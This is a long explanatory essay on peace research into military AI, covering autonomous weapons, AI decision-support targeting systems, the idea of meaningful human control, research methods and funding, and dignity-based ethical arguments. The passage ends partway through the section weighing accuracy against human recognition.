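# Military AI and human control over the use of force: the ethics and the evidence in peace research

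## Peace research and the decision to use force

Peace research is the academic study of why armed conflicts begin, how the parties fight them and how people can prevent, limit or end them. Scholars pursue it in universities and dedicated institutes, the best known of which are probably those in Oslo and Stockholm. Since the 2010s, some peace researchers have studied what happens to the human decision to use force when a weapon can find and attack targets by itself, or when software advises the people who attack.

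The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) began in 1959 as a section of a Norwegian institute for social research and became fully independent in 1966. Its founder, Johan Galtung, was a mathematician and sociologist who had already co-written a study of Gandhi's political ethics. Gleditsch (2020), in *Johan Galtung at 90*, recalls that the researchers took an international view of conflict rather than seeing it as "we" against "them". In his first editorial for the *Journal of Peace Research*, in 1964, Galtung wrote that peace research should not only judge existing policies but also be "peace search" and imagine new worlds. Not everyone in Cold War Norway welcomed this approach, and Tønnesson, in *From Controversy to Excellence*, writes of controversy from the first moment.

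Tønnesson credits the young institute with several ideas, including the distinction between "negative" and "positive" peace. Negative peace is the absence of war and other direct violence. Positive peace is a just peace, which also requires the absence of what Galtung called structural violence. This is harm caused by the way a society works rather than by anyone's weapon, as when poor people die of a curable disease. The distinction is still useful for sorting questions about military AI. Whether the technology makes wars more likely or deadlier is a question about negative peace. Questions about positive peace also cover, for instance, how the technology affects people whose phone records stay in a targeting database for years, including those who are never attacked.

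The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) followed in 1966, with a mandate for "scientific research on questions of conflict and cooperation". In *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (2026), Haggag, the institute's director, writes that during the Cold War it worked mainly on weapons of mass destruction, the arms trade and arms control. He also dates peace researchers' work on the militarization of space and AI to the late 1970s and 1980s, well before the present boom.

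Military academies and departments of strategic studies also study weapons, deterrence and the course of wars. Haggag concedes that the line between these fields and peace research is less clear than people assume, and says they differ in what the knowledge is for. Peace researchers want, at a minimum, to keep hostile relationships stable, and in the long run to overcome the conflict. Readers cannot always tell a study's purpose from the study itself. An experiment on whether operators trust a targeting aid too much would look much the same in a defence laboratory, where the goal might be to build an aid that operators can use faster.

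Some peace researchers want to keep their field separate from defence research. At a meeting of the Norwegian Academy of Science in May 2025, Norway's research minister described defence research as an expanding agenda that includes peace research. Sandvik (2025), a professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), questioned this from the floor and then wrote a reply. According to PRIO's summary, she argues that peace research must stay distinct from defence research. PRIO's *Do we need peace research when Norway is threatened by war?* is less categorical. It accepts that the field's theories and methods can help to keep Norway safe, but warns that a tradition of scholarship on global conflicts could decline if Norwegian security policy takes up too much attention.

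### An attack in four phases

Armed forces usually spread the decision to attack over a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle, which each military doctrine divides a little differently. In SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condensed several public doctrines, including those of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases.

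1. Setting goals. Commanders decide what their attacks should achieve: here, to cut the flow of ammunition.
2. Developing targets. Analysts go through drone footage, intercepted calls and satellite images. They draw up a list of depots, vehicles and perhaps people, and planners choose a weapon for each.
3. Executing the mission. Crews find the target, identify it and attack it.
4. Assessing the result. Staff work out what the attack destroyed and whether it served the goal.

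In practice the phases overlap and can run in either direction. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have taken shape in any of the first three, which strongly affects where to look for human control.

An AI-enabled decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to filter information, predict events or recommend actions, and leaves the decision to a person. It is used mainly from target development, the second phase of targeting, onwards. Blanchard and Bruun think that real help with setting overall goals, the first phase, is still mostly an aspiration, though wargames run with AI may shape those goals indirectly. During target development, the software can nominate targets, for example by flagging a man because his daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps planners choose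 a munition. Some commentators hope that software that maps the critical infrastructure around a target will improve estimates of civilian harm. During mission execution, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert its operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. After the attack, AI can help assess the damage.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) acts only in mission execution. Once someone has activated it, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does this by comparing sensor data with a target profile, the set of signatures that it treats as a target. An AWS need not use AI, and some people count landmines as AWS. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by the British NGO Article 36, gives the example of a commander who fires a sensor-fused munition, such as the SMArt 155, over an area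 she has chosen. Its sensors search the ground for a signature such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that fits. That object could be a tractor or a school bus, because their engines are also warm.

With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), people decide in advance what kind of target to attack, and the weapon selects the particular target. With an AI decision support system (AI-DSS), a person still chooses the particular target. If an AWS mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Armed forces want AWS because they can operate where the enemy jams communications, and can keep going longer and react faster than a crew. They want AI-DSS to help analysts who have more data than they can read.

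### Where the line blurs

Under the definitions above, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on its setting. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, such as an incoming missile, and the operator engages it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target independently of the operator. SIPRI's comparison accordingly ties the category more to how a force configures and commands a system, and to its rules of engagement, than to any property of the machine.

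Connecting decision support to live fire control can have a similar effect. Engineers have done this in some experimental programmes, so that the software cues a weapon automatically for the user. Habit can also have this effect, when an operator approves every recommendation because there is no time to check it or because the software is usually right. The operator then supervises in name only, and Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a "de facto" AWS. The underlying tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt is called automation bias.

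The distinction between autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and software that only recommends has some use, if only because it has legal consequences. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful. This duty plainly covers AWS, but experts and states have yet to settle how far it covers software that only recommends.

### The legal duties of an attacker

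International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict, and most arguments about military AI come back to three of its duties.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality means that even when the target is lawful, they must refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To comply with both rules, attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if circumstances change. For the army in the example, this means checking that the lorries carry ammunition and not flour, weighing the military value of destroying the depot against the expected harm to the families next door, perhaps striking at night, and stopping if a bus pulls up.

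Proportionality is the difficult rule for engineers because it requires a case-by-case judgement. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that nobody can state where the tipping point lies between expected harm and expected advantage, and that legal scholars and state institutions differ on what counts as each.

The user of an AWS makes that judgement before activating the weapon, so the concern is whether it will still hold when the weapon strikes, perhaps hours later and among people who have moved. The user of an AI-DSS makes it with the software's output in front of her, and the concern is how far she may rely on that output. Both sides of the debate agree that the duties rest on people, who may use automated tools to carry them out within limits, but they disagree about those limits. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the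 Red Cross, holds that attackers can in some circumstances meet these obligations by relying on an AWS. Article 36 (2016) argues, in effect, that a machine runs a process and never applies a legal rule, and that a person has to judge each attack on a specific military objective at the time.

### From the "loop" to meaningful human control

People often classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until she acts. She is on the loop if it attacks by itself while she watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if it attacks and she cannot intervene. A Patriot operator is in the loop in manual mode, and on the loop in auto-fire mode if the crew is attentive and can still intervene. A commander who has fired a SMArt 155 is out of the loop.

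These phrases are convenient but misleading, because they describe a person's position and leave out what she knows. Article 36 imagined an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. She is in the loop, but nobody would call that control. The commander with the sensor-fused round may have quite a lot of control if she picked a small patch of ground, looked at it a minute ago and knows what the sensors respond to. The phrases also cover only the last step of the cycle, so they leave out the analyst whose software put a name on the list a week earlier.

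The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of an argument over British policy. In 2011 a doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, an NGO, compared these statements and asked what control meant, since someone always sets some of a mission's parameters. It published its answer in London on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the subject of its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is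 not yet watertight* (2013).

That answer was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, the mission's aim and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

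Article 36 deliberately chose a vague adjective in the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks." In its later account, Article 36 bases the phrase on two premises, that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control and that mindless button-pressing does not count as control. It leaves states to negotiate the threshold between them. The words "over individual attacks" mattered more than the adjective, since without them one approval might cover a week of strikes across a province, but people dropped them. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase left open whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition.

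### From weapons to decision support

For about a decade, diplomats and researchers concentrated on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). According to SIPRI (2026), the international discussion began to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis in 2023, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to AI decision support systems (AI-DSS). Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly recommends targets quickly, and a human formally authorises each strike. A treaty banning all AWS would therefore not cover Habsora, but its use raises much the same question as the AWS debate, which is whether the person who approves an attack has really decided on it.

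Six views now compete for an answer, some of them held by peace researchers and others by the people they argue with.

- Machines must not decide to kill people, however accurately they might do it.
- Human control is what both law and moral responsibility require, because only people can carry the duties of an attacker and answer for the dead.
- Control is already being lost in practice, in the everyday use of systems that armed forces have treated as unremarkable.
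- Soldiers' moral judgement needs protection, since people who no longer exercise it may lose it.
- Autonomy can spare lives, if machines identify targets better than frightened or exhausted people do.
- The problem is war itself, and better control over targeting may only make killing more orderly.

Some of this disagreement is about values and can't be resolved with data, but evidence can help answer four questions. How far have armed forces adopted autonomous weapons and targeting software? Can people supervise such systems, given what experiments show about trust and bias? Has AI in targeting reduced harm to civilians, as its defenders expect? And can states agree on a rule about human control when each has a veto in the Geneva talks?

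## How the research programmes gather their evidence

Armed forces keep secret much of what peace researchers most want to know, such as how long an operator looked at a target before approving the strike. Some programmes work around this by reading legal and policy documents and questioning officials. Others survey the public instead. The choice of method largely determines which of the four questions a programme can help to answer.

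Vincent Boulanin leads the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme at SIPRI in Stockholm, which covers conventional, cyber and nuclear forces. SIPRI's list of its AI publications starts in 2019 and has 23 titles, about a third of them on nuclear weapons. In Oslo, Gregory Reichberg led PRIO's *Warring with Machines* project from January 2020 to December 2023. He and Jovana Davidovic now lead PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* project, which runs until June 2028. Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark, in Odense, began the AutoNorms project in August 2020. Its practical follow-up, AutoPractices, ran from June 2024 to December 2025.

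Several institutions in Germany do this research. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) brought together engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel to help the diplomats in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). Dahlmann and Dickow edited its first report, *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (2017). PEASEC, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, combines computer science with peace and conflict research (PEASEC, *Definition und ausgewählte Publikationen*). The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) publishes the CNTR Monitor, whose 2025 edition is on the AI reading list of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg shares a researcher, Ondřej Rosendorf, with the Peace Research Center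 Prague. The Prague centre, part of Charles University, has a laboratory for survey experiments. UNIDIR works alongside these institutions and writes mainly for states.

| Programme | Main question | Method and data | Funder or host | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, Governance of AI | What do law and existing promises require of states that use military AI? | Legal and policy documents, closed workshops, interviews with officials | Swedish core grant to the institute; project grants, some from defence ministries | Governments and diplomats |
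| PRIO, two projects | How can soldiers who fight alongside AI act responsibly, and how can designers reduce the ethical risks? | Philosophical analysis, done with officers and industry | Research Council of Norway | Military teachers, developers, buyers, regulators |
| AutoNorms and AutoPractices, Odense | How does the routine use of weapons change what states regard as acceptable? | Open-source catalogue of weapons, interviews, observation of UN meetings, workshops | European Research Council | Scholars; for AutoPractices, also practitioners |
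| iPRAW, Berlin | What should human control mean in a rule on autonomous weapons? | Discussion and reports by an expert panel | German Federal Foreign Office | Delegations in Geneva |
| PEASEC, Darmstadt (2025 study) | How do defence firms describe human control? | Analysis of the firms' narratives | Technical University of Darmstadt (host) | Scholars |
| Peace Research Center Prague | What makes people accept or reject autonomous weapons? | Survey experiments | Charles University (host) | Scholars |
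| UNIDIR | How should states govern military AI, in weapons and beyond? | Policy notes and briefings | British foreign ministry, for a 2025 note | States |

### Documents, closed rooms and philosophy

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a recent SIPRI report on how armed forces buy AI, is typical of the institute's method. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed public statements, policy documents and research literature, held a closed workshop, and interviewed selected procurement officials and other experts. This works well for finding out what states have promised, because the promises are public. Goussac and Boulanin could compare the principles of the United States, Britain, France and Japan with those of NATO and identify which ones recur.

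It is much harder to find out whether states keep their commitments. Goussac and Boulanin write that how states apply them in the new, faster buying procedures "remains difficult to establish". The interviews help a little, since officials may speak more frankly in confidence, but readers then can't tell who said what or check it with a second official. The report's case studies come from Ukraine, the United States and Britain. The last two publish far more about their defence purchases than China or Russia does, so the method tends to favour countries that are already open about what they buy.

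An expert panel such as iPRAW adds technical knowledge that a lawyer working alone would lack. If a diplomat proposes a safeguard, the panel's engineers can judge whether it could be built. But their agreement is still expert opinion and doesn't show that a tired crew would use the safeguard properly. The University of Bonn's *Research Project* on human-machine interfaces, part of a network funded by the German research ministry, addresses part of this problem. The Bonn researchers look for criteria of meaningful control and then explore how engineers could implement them.

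PRIO's projects produce arguments more than measurements. *Warring with Machines* aimed to write moral guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning. Philosophers are good at showing that a guideline contradicts itself, or that two people mean different things by "responsibility". Officers in the group can object when an example doesn't match how anyone commands a unit. But this method can't establish how soldiers behave. A philosopher may have an excellent argument that people lose their judgement when software does the judging for them, but someone would have to follow soldiers over time to find out whether they do, and how fast.

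### Studying practice from outside

AutoNorms needs more information from inside armed forces than the other programmes, because Bode argues that everyday practice creates norms before diplomats debate them. In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, Bode set out her original plan to combine a weapons database, interviews, participant observation, image analysis and surveys of public attitudes. However, most of the relevant practice happens at sites closed to the public. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) describes how the team coped with this.

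The team's members sat in on UN meetings as observers and talked to diplomats and experts on the sidelines. Over the years this earned them enough trust to get into expert meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. For technical detail they read manufacturers' press releases and brochures, and interviews with company representatives. They cross-checked the military systems against civilian products, which often contain much the same technology and come with better documentation.

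The cross-check is clever, but it covers only part of what the team wants to know. A civilian equivalent can show that a manufacturer's claim about image recognition is plausible, but not which mode an army uses when it runs the weapon, which matters a great deal for a system like the Patriot. A brochure may advertise automatic engagement to a country whose commanders never permit it. Firms also write brochures to sell weapons, so a catalogue built from them may overstate what the weapons can do.

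Accidents are the other main source. Bode told Ruigrok that she learned a lot about air-defence systems from friendly-fire cases, because more people then spoke up and more reports appeared. Researchers can use an accident report to trace in detail how a crew came to trust a wrong identification, but not to work out how often this happens. For that, they would also need to know how often crews correctly overruled the machine, and hardly anyone publishes reports on those cases. Accident records can also understate errors. An air force that shoots down an ally's jet will have to investigate, whereas a strike on the wrong family in a place that no investigator can reach may never be recorded.

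Researchers also have to interpret practices to identify norms, which AutoNorms defines as "understandings of appropriateness". Suppose an operator has ten seconds to approve an engagement, which Bode says sometimes happens. The operator's superiors may think ten seconds is enough, or they may think it far too short but accept it because the incoming missile leaves them no choice. The timing is the same in both cases, so researchers can tell which understanding the superiors hold only from what people say or write about it, and the people who know often can't talk.

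The coverage of countries is also uneven. Bode planned to study the United States, China, Japan and Russia, and the project later added France and India. By January 2025, according to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's report on the European Union's research portal CORDIS, the team had started tracking norms in China, Russia and the United States in military, diplomatic, civilian technology and popular culture settings. It could not watch military exercises in Russia or China, so its knowledge of those two countries depends heavily on published material and on what people will tell foreigners. The whole field has this weakness. None of the 18 external members of *Warring with Machines* worked at a Chinese or Russian institution.

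AutoPractices aimed to change the habits that AutoNorms had described. The plan in CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies* was to map current practices, agree on better ones with practitioners at three workshops, and put the result into a toolkit. The Center for War Studies (2026) in Odense published a report from the project in January. Workshops like these are a sensible way to learn what engineers and officers would find workable. A separate test would be needed to find out whether the agreed practices make operators better at catching mistakes.

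### Defence firms' publicity as data

*Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare* (2025), by Riebe, Gonsior and colleagues at PEASEC, examines the defence industry's narratives about human control of autonomous weapons. Relying on manufacturers' claims would be a defect in a catalogue of weapons, but here the claims themselves are the object of study. The researchers want to know what picture of control a firm offers to buyers and the public, whether or not it is accurate. Secrecy is no obstacle, since firms want people to see their publicity.

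Opinio Juris' *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025) examines the virtual demonstrations that defence technology companies publish, reading the images together with the commentary and the experts who appear on screen. It argues that companies use the videos to claim "epistemic authority", presenting themselves as the people who know what future war will be like. They do this partly by portraying algorithmic warfare as a strategic necessity for Western armed forces. In the videos, large numbers of expendable autonomous weapons, run from a command platform at machine speed, appear to be the only way to win.

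That finding is about a message, so it doesn't show how the weapons perform outside an animation or whether a defence minister who watched the video believed it. A study of narratives also depends on which companies and material the researchers select, and a firm may say something quite different in a confidential tender. The message could still matter a good deal if buyers have no other source of information. Goussac and Boulanin warn that hype about AI can obscure what it can do, and want procurement authorities to keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims.

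### Asking the public

The Prague researchers avoid the problem of military secrecy by studying people who hold no military secrets. In a survey experiment, respondents read a short scenario in which the researchers randomly vary a detail. If respondents who read different versions give different answers, the detail is very probably the cause. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka used this method on a large sample of Americans to test three worries about autonomous weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that nobody can be held responsible, and that death by machine is undignified.

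The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment conducted in Brazil, Germany, China and the United States. The researchers registered its design in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. They varied the information about targeting risks, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They included several countries because almost all earlier experiments had used American respondents, and varied the enemy because many had used terrorist targets, which may inflate approval.

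Of all the studies here, this one has the strongest claim to have shown a cause, but it is also the furthest from a real decision about force. Respondents know nobody in the target area, and they learn about the risk from a paragraph they have no reason to doubt, while a public at war may hear nothing about it or hear something false. The Chinese sample is valuable because the field has so little evidence from China, but it covers citizens, not the armed forces, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a weapon their government might own. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *PRCP Experimental Lab*, the lab also studies elites, whose attitudes probably matter more for policy.

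### Who pays, and who opens the door

Governments pay for most of this research, on terms that give researchers very different amounts of freedom. SIPRI gets a core grant from the Swedish parliament, which has held steady at 28.4 million kronor, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report 2023*. Its strategic funding from the Swedish foreign ministry fell from 32.5 million kronor in 2022 to 20 million in 2023, according to the *Annual Report 2024*. An institute that loses this kind of funding will probably look for more project grants, which usually come with a topic. For example, the Canadian defence department and the Dutch defence ministry, which both buy weapons, paid for the procurement report.

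Research council grants leave scholars more independent of the state than direct government funding does. Bode proposed AutoNorms herself and won €1,499,759 from the European Research Council, which relies on other scholars to judge applications. By contrast, iPRAW's money came directly from the German Federal Foreign Office, as its *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) acknowledges. That ministry also negotiates in the talks that the panel was advising.

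A long list of donors with opposed interests gives some protection against slanted conclusions, because it would be hard to slant a conclusion in a way that pleased them all. SIPRI's list for 2020 includes 1,372,222 kronor from the Chinese embassy and 1.5 million francs from the Swiss defence department, and its list for 2023 includes Taiwan's defence ministry. These are grants to the institute as a whole, so they don't reveal who paid for work on AI. However, most of the large donors are states or bodies that states control, and they might well all prefer rules that suit states.

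Funding probably influences which questions researchers ask more than how they answer them. Goussac and Boulanin describe why states want to acquire military AI faster and write that this "makes sense." They insist that buyers ask whether and why they need a given system, but a report on how to buy responsibly is unlikely to conclude that a country should buy nothing. PRIO's current project likewise aims to reduce the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons, with assessment tools for firms, investors and procurement teams that will be of little use to anyone who thinks such weapons are wrong in principle.

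PRIO has also gone further than the others in working with armed forces. Of the 18 external members of *Warring with Machines*, seven held posts at military academies or colleges, six of them American, and an eighth worked for the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. The project needed teachers and developers because it wanted to improve how academies teach ethics and how developers design their systems. Bode points out that engineers decide during design and testing whether an operator will be able to understand and question an output, and that less can be changed once a force is using the system. Researchers who keep their distance may therefore produce accurate findings too late to influence the design.

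Whoever grants access can also withdraw it, so a researcher who depends on the next invitation has a reason to soften her criticism, and outsiders can't see what she left out. Familiarity may also soften criticism, though more slowly. If Bode is right that routine practice shapes what people regard as acceptable, this presumably applies to researchers who spend years among those routines. Her own record is only mildly reassuring. According to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), she served on a commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry set up and the British foreign ministry supported. She still argues in public for binding international law and warns that operators can become rubber stamps, but neither ministry necessarily minds hearing this.

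On balance, researchers' closeness to the military seems worth its drawbacks for studying how a system works or how a crew uses it, since outsiders mostly can't find out. It is a poor basis for deciding whether armed forces should have the system at all, and Sandvik's demand that peace research stay distinct from defence research is most persuasive on that question.

The programmes are not very independent of one another either. SIPRI says that its researcher Alexander Blanchard "contributed significantly" to AutoPractices. Anja Dahlmann, who co-edited iPRAW's first report, is a co-author of the Prague group's four-country experiment. Bode collaborates with UNIDIR and served on the commission for which two UNIDIR researchers, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), wrote *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*. The British foreign ministry funded the series in which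 it appeared. Such overlap is normal in a small field and often useful, but when SIPRI, the Odense researchers and UNIDIR agree about human control, their agreement should count for less than three separate findings would.

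## The view that machines must not decide to kill people

Surveys and workshops can show how people use autonomous weapon systems (AWS), but they cannot settle whether a machine may ever decide to kill someone. Many opponents of these weapons say that it may not, even if it hits the right person and the attack is lawful. They usually appeal to human dignity, the worth that every person has by being human. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) is an early and full statement of this view. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, whose founding statement already rejected the idea that machines should decide to kill people.

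Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, divides the debate into two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is about results. He imagines a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the outcomes of attacks and try to tell whether a human or a machine chose the targets. The second, "Should they do it?", remains open even if the machines pass. Heyns, who raised the issue at the UN in 2013 as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, calls the prospect "death by algorithm" and answers no for any weapon without meaningful human control.

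The argument behind that answer has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone recognises that a human life is at stake and decides to take it.
2. A machine that compares sensor data with a target profile cannot recognise this.
3. When an AWS selects a person to attack, no human being has done the recognising for it.
4. So killing a person with an AWS wrongs that person, even when the attack is lawful and accurate.

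Critics mostly do not challenge the second premise. Human Rights Watch defends it by arguing that machines are not living beings, so they cannot understand or respect the value of a life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Campaigners rarely spell out the third premise, though much of the dispute depends on it.

Asaro supports the first premise by comparing war with the courts. Even if software reached fewer wrong verdicts than judges do, he would not let it try anyone, because due process includes the right to question a rule and to have a person consider whether it fits the case. Likewise, he thinks a death in war is arbitrary unless someone has made an informed decision about it. In his view, an officer may delegate the authority to kill to a subordinate, who is then accountable for its use, but not to a machine, which can't be held accountable. The comparison is imperfect,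 because a defendant gets a hearing and a soldier under attack doesn't, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. But Asaro's argument requires only that someone has considered the case.

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. Nagel held that whatever we do to someone intentionally, even trying to kill him, must be "aimed at him as a subject". Telling soldiers from civilians therefore involves acknowledging the target as a person who might have a right not to be attacked, and looking for whatever makes him a legitimate target. If a machine makes the choice, Sparrow writes, there is in some sense no one who decides whether the target should live or die.

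### Mines, missiles and commanders

Artillery shells don't recognise people either, and in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin observes that we don't demand moral reflection from other weapons, because they are incapable of it. He suggests that if an attack does require reflection, the people who design and deploy the robot could do it.

Sparrow raises this objection to his own side's argument. If a robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who releases it and the people she means to kill. An officer who launches a cruise missile rarely knows who is at the target. A soldier who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill, because that depends on who steps on it. If the officer and the soldier can still respect their victims in Nagel's sense, it is hard to see why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon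 can't.

Sparrow replies that the comparison may count against the older weapons, since landmines and anonymous long-range killing also make many people uneasy. He also argues that the more enthusiasts praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is for them to claim that its choices are the commander's. But he concedes that this second reply depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some of the weapons in development probably have no agency and just carry out their users' intentions.

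Sparrow therefore falls back on convention, arguing that what counts as respect depends partly on what people generally take it to be. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Surveys find that people strongly dislike the idea of robots licensed to kill, so Sparrow concludes that sending one expresses contempt too. Some object that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a crewed helicopter fires it. Sparrow replies that a commander who sends a robot is using the whole robot, not just the missile, as her means of killing, and that people find this means disrespectful.

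Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case "much weaker than critics might prefer", although he thinks it can still justify a treaty. Another weakness is that conventions change. If Bode is right that routine use shapes what people regard as acceptable, the spread of AWS could weaken the feeling that Sparrow relies on. Some of the public's hostility may also come from fear of accidents, which is a worry about accuracy more than respect.

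### The sniper and the munition

Suppose a soldier is guarding an ammunition depot. In one version, a sniper watches him through her scope, concludes that he is an enemy soldier on duty, and shoots him. In the other, a commander activates a loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Its target profile matches anyone carrying a rifle, and an hour later it finds the guard and strikes him. Both attacks are lawful, kill him instantly and harm nobody else.

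In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) reports Heyns's objection that the target of an AWS has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. The guard would notice no difference, because he doesn't know the sniper is there and can't plead with her either. But the sniper can change her mind. She can hold her fire if he drops his rifle and raises his hands, and if she sees that he is a terrified boy, she may let him live although the law allows her to shoot. Engineers might one day build a munition that detects surrender, so part of the difference comes down to accuracy. The remaining difference would be the possibility of mercy, which the law doesn't require.

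Sharkey also reports a distinction, from a study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, between the killer's duties and the rights of the person killed. The dignity argument seems more convincing as a claim about the killer's duties. The sniper owes her attention to the life she is taking, whether or not the guard ever learns of it. If she withholds it, she can still wrong him, just as someone who secretly reads your letters wrongs you even if you never find out.

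Real snipers may fall short of this. A sniper who regards the guard as vermin fails Nagel's test as badly as any machine. Asaro reasonably replies that the failures of people under stress don't justify lowering the standard for a decision to kill.

The problem is harder if we replace the sniper with a gunner who shells the guard post from ten kilometres away. She has never seen the guard, and attacks because she knows that enemy soldiers hold the post. In this version, the commander watches live drone video, sees the guard and two others in uniform, and activates the munition over that post for only five minutes. The gunner's distance can't be what makes her respectful, and the commander has looked more closely at the guard than she has.

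Heyns seems to accept this. When an operator sends a weapon into terrain without civilians, he holds that the operator, not the machine, has distinguished civilians from combatants. He also sees no special reason to ban weapons that stay under meaningful human control. The third premise is therefore true of some AWS and false of others. The longer and more widely a munition searches, the less anyone has considered the people it will encounter, so the argument is strong against a munition that searches a town for people for hours, but weak against one that a commander releases over a post she has just looked at.

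### Whether "dignity" is too vague

Some critics would drop the word "dignity" altogether. In a post on the ICRC's law blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Ariadna Pop asks what it means to call AWS incompatible with dignity. In Sharkey's summary of her answer, dignity could lie in people's ability to make their own choices, but then any force that harms them violates it. Dignity could also be a high rank that everyone now shares. Being killed by something of lower rank might insult that rank, but campaigners don't argue this.

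Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic in Sharkey's review, would confine dignity to a minimum set of individual rights, such as the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. He thinks soldiers have a weaker complaint than civilians because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though many conscripts hardly can. Civilians may live in such dread of AWS that it violates their dignity, but remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread. Adam Saxton adds that war in general sacrifices people to military aims, so a weapon's autonomy can't by itself be what violates dignity. He would keep enough human control for people to remain responsible, and sees no need for a ban.

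Kantian versions of the argument are especially vulnerable to this kind of criticism. In *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Ulgen argues that AWS deny the equality of persons. Sharkey explains Ulgen's reasoning, which is that the attackers escape physical risk while their targets face more of it. But a drone pilot in an office is just as safe, so this reasoning also applies to weapons that humans control remotely.

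Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, reply that the law of war already depends on vague ideas, including "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". This answers the complaint about vagueness, but not Birnbacher's point that AWS aren't special once "dignity" has a precise meaning. A better reply is to argue without the word, as the premises above do. Someone who accepts Birnbacher's short list of rights can still believe that a decision to kill needs a person's attention. Sharkey concludes that AWS offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, and that opponents should use the dignity argument only alongside others.

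### Accuracy against recognition

If AWS killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Whether they would kill fewer is a separate question, but the dignity argument has to hold even if they would. Heyns calls human compliance with the law of war appallingly low and accepts that machines may come to save many lives, but he would still forbid full autonomy.

Asaro tries to avoid choosing between accurate software and human decisions. If software is better than people at telling civilians from combatants, a person can make the decision with its help, and civilians benefit from both. This would often work, but not when the enemy jams communications or there is no time to consult a person, and these are the conditions for which armed forces most want autonomy.

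Sparrow rejects the comparison with human soldiers. He argues that someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. That is right about negligence, but a commander choosing between two methods is in a different position, because if she picks the one that kills three, she has to justify the additional death.

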